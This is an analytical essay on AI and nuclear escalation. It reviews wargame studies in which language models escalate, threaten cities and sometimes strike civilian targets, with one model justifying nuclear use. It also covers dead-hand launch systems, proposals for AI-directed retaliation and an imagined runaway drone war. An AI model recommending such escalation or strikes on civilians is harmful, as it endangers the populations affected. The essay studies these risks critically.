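In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for this research by having copies of one model play eight invented countries for 14 turns. They ran this game ten times for each of five models in each of three scenarios, or 150 games in all. Every model escalated at first, even without provocation, and none showed a clear tendency to de-escalate later. Nuclear strikes made up at most 0.2% of actions for each of the four models with safety training. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 without that training, chose them about 7% of the time and once wrote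 as its justification, "We have it! Let's use it."

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in twelve newer models. But the players in Rivera's games could only choose which country to attack, not which target within it. A nuclear strike on a missile silo and one on a capital were the same move, so the results cannot show a shift from targeting soldiers to targeting civilians.

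In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted the same design to measure directly which kinds of targets models chose. In the game, six countries fought an air war, and players could take up to three of 30 actions each turn. Five of the actions were strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals, refugee camps and residential areas. Each of three models played 30 games.

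| Model | Games with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per game | Dual-use strikes per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Six players with three actions a turn for 14 turns can take up to 252 actions in a game. If they chose at random, they would hit civilian targets about 42 times. Even LLaMA-3.1 did so fewer than four times, so the models mostly avoided hospitals and homes. They avoided power plants and railway stations much less, the kind of target air forces have often turned to in real stand-off wars.

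The attacks also became more harmful as the games went on. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an estimated death toll based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from about 17 estimated deaths per strike in the first four turns to 28 in the last five. Gartzke would expect this if early strikes settled nothing and players then looked for more painful targets. But the average leaves out strikes on military targets, so it could rise even if players attacked soldiers as often as before. The models also received a summary of recent attacks before each turn, and may simply have copied the growing violence.

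### Threats against cities in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a series of crises. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. Each turn, both players secretly chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

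In 95% of the games, at least one player escalated to the level of a tactical nuclear strike (a limited strike on a military target) or higher. Payne's count includes two types of move that only threaten a larger attack, so nuclear weapons may have been used in somewhat fewer games. In 76% of the games, at least one player threatened major cities or went further.

Attacks on cities were much rarer. The most extreme option was a nuclear attack on the enemy's "capital and population centers", and players reached it in three games. Gemini chose it in one, launching an all-out attack by the fourth turn. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme option, but a rule that simulates accidents raised its move to the maximum. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had written that its strikes should avoid population centres.

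The models therefore threatened cities far more often than they attacked them, as Schelling might have expected, but the threats did not work well. After a move at any nuclear level, including signals, the opponent backed down to a less aggressive move only 25% of the time. No model in any game chose any of the eight concessions available, even the smallest. They behaved like Gartzke's defeated government, which can still refuse to give in, although human governments in the same position have often given way.

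These games cannot separate attacks on civilians from attacks on leaders, because the highest option destroys both the capital and the population, and no option kills only the enemy's president.

### How the rules produce the results

Payne's scoring rewards escalation. The player who chooses the more aggressive move gains territory, and gains more when the gap between the two moves is larger. A threat against cities counts for its full value only after someone has reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike, so reaching that level makes later threats more useful. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths don't lower a player's score. A model that escalated may have been playing the game well, so its choices are weak evidence of what it would advise a government that would have to live with the destruction.

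The instructions also matter. The scenario in which Gemini launched its attack included a warning to players that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Its most aggressive move in a typical game without a deadline was to deploy tactical nuclear weapons closer to the front, whereas with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening cities. This looks like the desperation that Downes found in human governments, but the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

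The newest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used 151 scenarios written by experts instead of a game. The researchers gave the scenarios to eight models, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time. They chose to use the weapons in less than 2% of answers.

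Nearly every one of Payne's games included nuclear strikes, and part of the gap between that and this result comes from the number of decisions in each game. His games averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions between two players. With a 2% chance of a nuclear strike at each decision, 47% of games would contain at least one. Differences in the rules and scenarios probably explain the rest. Claude never chose nuclear use in the benchmark, yet a slightly older version reached the tactical nuclear level or higher in 86% of its games for Payne.

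The answers were also unstable. The models gave the same answer in all five attempts at an escalation question only 43% of the time. They chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. They also cite research in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. One run of one scenario is therefore very weak evidence of a model's general tendencies.

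The table shows how little these studies can say about targets.

| Study | Size | Targets on offer | Attacks on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 models, 150 games | A country as a whole | Not measured |
| Drinkall | 3 models, 90 games | Military, dual-use and civilian sites | In about 17–67% of games, depending on the model |
| Payne | 3 models, 21 games | Military sites, or the capital and cities together | In 3 games, once by choice |
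| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, about 380,000 answers | None named | Not measured |

None of the four studies had people play the same games for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive. One possible reason is that a simulation doesn't make players feel the effects of a war, though human officers can at least imagine them, such as having to write to a dead pilot's parents. Rivera and colleagues cite the scholar John Emery's suggestion that older computerised wargames led to nuclear use more often because they left out the moral and human costs.

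Leaving out the consequences of soldiers' deaths also makes it hard to tell what automation changes. In Payne's games, the player sees a destroyed army only as a lower percentage of fighting strength and hears nothing about funerals or angry voters, so every side is in effect already fighting with machines. To test the effect of automation, researchers would have to give some players soldiers whose deaths had such consequences and give others robots.

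### The experiment still to run

The claim depends on several steps, and the experiments cover only some of them. The first step is that losing machines does not hurt a government enough to change its mind, and Lin-Greenberg's wargames support this for a single lost drone. Sagan and Valentino's survey suggests that many Americans would let their government attack civilians, but mainly to save soldiers' lives. The experiments with language models are relevant to what military software might recommend, and only Drinkall's games separate civilian targets from military ones.

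Nobody has tested whether a government would target civilians or leaders because the enemy has no soldiers left to kill. A war game to test this would start after one side's robots had beaten the other's and the loser had refused to concede. The researchers would vary whether the enemy still had soldiers in the field, and let players choose targets from among its factories, drone crews, power stations, cities, leaders and remaining machines. A second version would put players on the losing side.

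An inexpensive first step would be a survey that repeats the Iran scenario, telling half the respondents that the invasion would kill 20,000 soldiers and the other half that it would destroy 20,000 robots. With about 385 people in each half, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in support for the bombing from 50% to 40%. If support rose when only robots were at stake, that would be the first direct experimental evidence for the claim.

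## What fear of a strike on leaders does to escalation

Killing leaders rarely makes a government collapse, but governments still fear it and prepare for it. If only a president can order a nuclear launch, an enemy that kills the president in the first minutes of a war might never face retaliation. A government can reduce this danger by dispersing its command posts, authorising other people in advance to retaliate, or automating part of the response. Each precaution makes retaliation more certain after a real attack, but also makes it easier to launch by mistake.

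Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call this the "always-never dilemma". Nuclear forces must always be ready to fire on a valid order and must never fire without one. In the table, an attack has an 80% chance of killing each person who can order a launch, and each of them has a 0.1% chance of wrongly ordering one during a crisis.

| People who can order a launch | Chance that at least one survives an attack | Chance of a mistaken launch in a crisis |
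|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 99% | 2% |

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently, but one false alarm could mislead all of them. Requiring two people to agree would lower the risk. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that Russian missile crews need a code from at least two of three briefcases, held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff.

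Fear also changes how people interpret warnings. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days. If the chance of a real attack today is 1 in 100,000, an alarm is about 9% likely to be real. If an enemy has just bombed the capital and officers now put the chance at 1 in 1,000, they should think the same alarm is 91% likely to be real. If they have misjudged the enemy's plans, they will probably believe a false alarm.

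Something similar happened with conventional weapons in Iran. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. Five days later Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for an American response. An Iranian crew then shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said that the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile, could not reach headquarters and had ten seconds to decide.

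### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, to retaliate even if a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. If leaders suspected an attack, they could send a preliminary command that connected the system without ordering a launch. A reserve command post could then order a launch, but only if it detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. Special missiles would fly over the country and radio the order directly to the silos.

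On 13 November 1984, the Soviet military tested this with real missiles, according to *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, that missile relayed the order to another in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to a test range in Kamchatka.

Researchers disagree about how much of this was automatic. Blair, who interviewed people who had designed and operated the system, wrote that a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and machines did the rest. Podvig cites Soviet documents showing that officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but it had too little support and never operated. The documents are the better evidence on whether that mode operated, but they don't show how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had to refuse.

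Perimeter may have made a mistaken war less likely. The journalist Nicholas Thompson argued in an interview carried by KPBS (2009) that the system existed mainly to restrain Soviet leaders. When radar showed incoming missiles, they might have had ten minutes to decide whether to fire before they died. If they trusted Perimeter to retaliate for them, they could wait to see whether the missiles were real. This would also explain why they kept Perimeter secret, since it could have deterred Americans only if they knew about it.

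Podvig's account of Soviet planning supports this argument. The Soviet Union generally planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before retaliating, and might not have responded to a single one. But because the preliminary command was not a launch order, leaders could have sent it fairly readily. After that, avoiding a mistaken war would have depended on fewer people and on sensors and communications working.

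Perimeter is still in service. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was on duty, and Ryabikhin treats reports that it now uses AI as unconfirmed. In 2024 Russia also changed its nuclear doctrine to allow nuclear use if it has reliable data about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones towards its territory. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night without provoking a nuclear response, so Russian leaders do not respond automatically when this threshold is met.

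### North Korea's law and constitution

A law North Korea passed in September 2022 requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, this was the country's first such provision, and it was meant to show that killing Kim Jong Un would not disarm North Korea. The law also allows the use of nuclear weapons when an attack on the nuclear command body is merely imminent, as CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* explains. A false report of a plan to kill Kim could therefore be enough to trigger a nuclear strike.

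Kim Jong Un has reason to worry, because South Korea openly plans precision strikes on the North's missile launchers and decision-makers under concepts it calls Kill Chain and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation.

The word "automatically" probably does not mean that a computer would decide. The law also creates a command body, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from the decision to the launch. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), an analysis from a website that specialises in North Korea, concludes that people would probably carry out a strike Kim had planned in advance. It compares this with other ways of keeping the threat of retaliation alive:

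- **A successor** could keep political control and end the war, but might decide not to retaliate in order to survive. Naming one could also create a rival to Kim.
- **Officers with advance authority** could respond quickly if they lost contact with Kim, but might know too little about what was happening to avoid a mistaken launch.
- **A mixed system** would give some commanders authority over short-range weapons while Kim kept control of the missiles that can reach Japan or the United States.

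A plan that depends on Kim's prior orders suits a ruler who distrusts his generals. But if enemies doubt that the plan would work during a war, they have more reason to kill him, and he has more reason to fire before they can. Measures that make killing him less useful also let more people start a nuclear war.

North Korea has since moved towards sharing that authority. Under Article 89 of its revised constitution, which South Korea published in May 2026, Kim may delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this the country's first mention of delegation. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the article merely made public an arrangement that had probably existed for years. Both could be right, since the 2022 law required a strike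 that Kim had planned in advance, whereas the constitution lets him give the decision to others. Nobody outside the country knows whether he has delegated it.

The historian Andrei Lankov told The News that "Iran was the wake-up call" (*North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed*). The killing of Khamenei may have influenced the changes North Korea's assembly made to the constitution the following month. It cannot have prompted the rule on automatic strikes, which predates it by more than three years.

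North Korea's growing arsenal adds to the pressure to delegate launch authority. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) gives an estimate of 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July 2026, with the capacity to produce another 7 to 18 a year. Launchers that scatter to survive an attack may lose contact with Pyongyang, and without advance authority their crews could not retaliate.

The United States threatens to end Kim Jong Un's regime if he uses nuclear weapons. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, doubts that it could carry out this threat, because Iran's government survived even though the attackers knew where many of its leaders were. He argues that American intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good. An attack on Kim could therefore leave his regime in power and still trigger a nuclear launch.

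### Proposals for an American dead hand

The United States also gave commanders advance authority to retaliate, an arrangement that involved more people and less machinery than Perimeter. Blair writes that such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s and applied if commanders lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving presidents too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and order it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), they suggested that the United States might need an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs" its strategic forces, using responses chosen in advance.

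The case for a machine that responds automatically goes back to Schelling, who imagined a "little black box" of this kind. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, explains that an enemy has less reason to test a government's nerve if the response doesn't depend on it. But the enemy has to believe that the box works, and software is hard to demonstrate before a war. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to a game of chicken in which a driver tears out the steering wheel but has no way to show the other driver.

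AI would also have little data to learn from, because no country has ever launched a surprise nuclear missile attack and there are no records of what the preparations for one look like. An enemy could feed the system false data. Keeping a person in charge might not prevent a mistake. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles in the Iraq war shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final decision to fire but trusted their automated systems. Army investigators found that such trust was common among Patriot units.

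The United States also needs such a system less than North Korea does, because its submarines can retaliate after an attack on Washington. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries with secure forces to take fewer risks with automation. O'Brien (2019) opposed the idea within a month in *Whither Skynet?*, and Lowther (2019) acknowledged in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that most of the reaction had been critical.

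### What military AI adds to the fear

AI can make leaders easier to find by searching phone records, camera footage and satellite images for patterns that people would miss. It could also help an attacker find the mobile missile launchers that many countries rely on for retaliation. According to Podvig, Soviet planners once assumed that only 15% of their mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that those launchers could still destroy 80 American targets. If better tracking had cut that share to 3%, the remaining launchers could have destroyed about 16 targets.

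Small arsenals are much more vulnerable. If a country has 20 launchers and each has a 15% chance of surviving, the chance of losing all of them is about 4%. If each has a 3% chance of surviving, the chance of losing them all is 54%. But an attacker would need to find and hit them almost at once, before the rest could fire. Israel had twelve days to hunt Iran's launchers in June 2025, and Iran kept firing throughout.

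A government may take precautions against a capability its enemy does not have. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that the risks countries take with AI in nuclear forces depend partly on what they believe about its progress. If North Korea's leaders wrongly believed that American software could track every launcher, they might give launch authority to the crews.

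Computers can also reinforce a government's existing fears. In the 1980s the KGB used a program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength and warn when the Soviet Union might need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to report what their leaders already believed about American intentions, so the program's calculations reflected those beliefs. China may be susceptible to a similar problem. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and that China is investing in AI partly to detect attacks sooner.

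Faster targeting leaves the other side less time to work out what an attack means. An air force that can hit a thousand targets in a day may destroy headquarters, radars and communication links within hours, even if it wants only to win a conventional war. The defender may also use some of those sites to control nuclear weapons. The nuclear policy scholar James Acton warned in 2018 that a defender could mistake such strikes for preparations for a nuclear attack.

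Ukraine has already taken this risk. In May 2024 its drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that detects nuclear missiles, and in June 2025 they hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, although since 2020 its doctrine had allowed their use in response to attacks that undermined its ability to retaliate. But Russia has many other radars and launchers, and it knew that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. An American attack on the same radar would have frightened Russia much more.

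### How machines could calm a crisis

Better warning systems could make leaders less likely to fire on a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system gave a false warning of incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later put the chance of a real attack at about 50%, but he reported a malfunction. His screen had displayed the word "launch", although the satellites had only detected flashes. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that showing operators what the sensors measured would make them less likely to trust a false alarm, though they would need longer to interpret the data.

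Automation could also keep leaders in contact with their forces. If an enemy destroyed communication satellites, drones could relay messages in their place, and software could reroute traffic around damaged links. A government that expects its orders to get through has less reason to authorize commanders in advance to act without them.

Governments can also tolerate losing machines more easily than losing people, as Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That December a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the exchange that followed ended with the United States killing Soleimani, a senior Iranian commander. Other things had changed in those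 six months, but the sequence fits poorly with the claim that a lack of human losses pushes states towards attacking leaders.

Nuclear-armed governments have also tolerated what they called attempts on their leaders. In May 2023 two drones exploded over the Kremlin, and Russia accused Ukraine of trying to kill President Putin, which Ukraine denied. Russia threatened revenge but did not use nuclear weapons. Putin was not in the building, though, and Russia's command system was intact, so the incident is weak evidence of how Russia would respond to a successful attack.

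### Threatening AI data centres

Some strategists want rivals to threaten the computers that make AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country that tried to gain a decisive lead by building AI far more capable than people would have its project sabotaged by rivals. Those rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. All three think the fear of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying.

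To limit the danger, they also propose that governments agree in advance on the steps of escalation and build large AI data centres far from cities. A strike on a remote data centre would kill far fewer people than a strike on a capital, and it might give a frightened government an alternative to attacking the rival's leaders.

But the proposal would add commercial buildings to the places that states prepare in peacetime to attack. The buildings' civilian customers could suffer too, as banks did in the Gulf. A government that could not reach the processors might attack the power stations that supply them or the engineers who know how to rebuild them. Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists shows how readily a campaign against a technology can extend to the people who make it.

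Deciding when to attack would also be hard. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that governments cannot reliably observe how close a rival is to such a system. Under this proposal, a state might have to attack first based on an intelligence estimate, rather than retaliate after an attack it can see, as in nuclear deterrence.

Military use of AI makes the threat even more dangerous. If a country runs its air defences or targeting software in the same data centres as its AI research, it could mistake an attack on that research for an attempt to blind its armed forces. It might respond as governments do when they fear for their leaders, by hiding its computers, spreading them out and letting them do more without instructions. That would make it even harder for rivals to judge what the country was building.

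### Promises of human control

The main diplomatic restraint is a promise to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made this promise in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima in November 2024. None of these commitments includes a way to check that a country is keeping it.

American and Chinese leaders discussed military AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China's account referred more broadly to keeping AI "always under human control". The two governments have therefore left open which decisions they mean, how much a person must know before approving one, and whether approving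 a long list of targets at once would count as human involvement.

Even a strict promise of human control would do little about launch authority granted in advance. A Soviet bunker officer who launched after losing contact with Moscow would have counted as a human in control, as would a North Korean commander using authority Kim had delegated. Such a promise would prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war on its own, but a frightened officer could still start one because of a false report.

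UN talks on autonomous weapons address another part of the problem. In December 2024, 166 countries in the General Assembly voted for further talks, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. A group of government experts in Geneva had a mandate to draft the elements of an agreement before a treaty conference in November 2026, but it works by consensus, so any one country can block a result. In 2025 a majority in the General Assembly also backed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which the United States and Russia opposed.

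These talks cover how weapons make decisions but not which targets states should leave alone. A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan is a more relevant precedent. The two countries promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. The agreement does not cover leaders or command posts. Extending it to command systems would be difficult because each side would have to reveal sites it wants to hide, and many of those sites also direct conventional forces.

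### Which routes to escalation have the best evidence

The table ranks the routes by the strength of the evidence that they exist, not by how much damage they could do.

| Rank | Route | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fear of losing leaders leads states to share or partly automate launch authority | Soviet, American and North Korean arrangements | Secrecy hides how they work in practice |
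| 2 | People under pressure act on a false warning | The airliner over Tehran and the Patriot crews | Both cases involved conventional weapons |
| 3 | A state mistakes conventional strikes for preparation for nuclear war | Ukraine's attacks on a Russian radar and bombers | Neither led to nuclear use |
| 4 | AI that finds leaders and launchers makes states fire sooner | Attacks on Iran's leaders, and Soviet and Chinese fears of surprise attack | AI's own contribution is hard to isolate |
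| 5 | Threats to data centres lead to a wider war | Iran's attacks in the Gulf | They took place in a war that had already begun |
| 6 | Automated forces escalate without a human decision | Simulations and imagined scenarios | No known case between states |

The sharing of authority in the first route is well documented, but it has not yet led to an unwanted nuclear launch. Decades without one show that the annual risk is not very high, but not that it is negligible. If the risk were 1% a year, a country would still have a 67% chance of going 40 years without an unwanted launch.

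The last route, automatic retaliation, is the one films and novels favour. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine governments programming "red lines" into fleets of millions of drones to look tough in negotiations. One fleet crosses a line, another retaliates automatically, and each response crosses a further line until the war kills almost everyone. Leaders find it hard to call the drones back, partly because doing so would look weak. The scenario is right that a government relying on automatic threats may no longer be able to make an exception when an opponent crosses a line by accident. But it assumes that governments would give up the power to stop their own forces, which Soviet leaders declined to do even when they feared a surprise nuclear attack.
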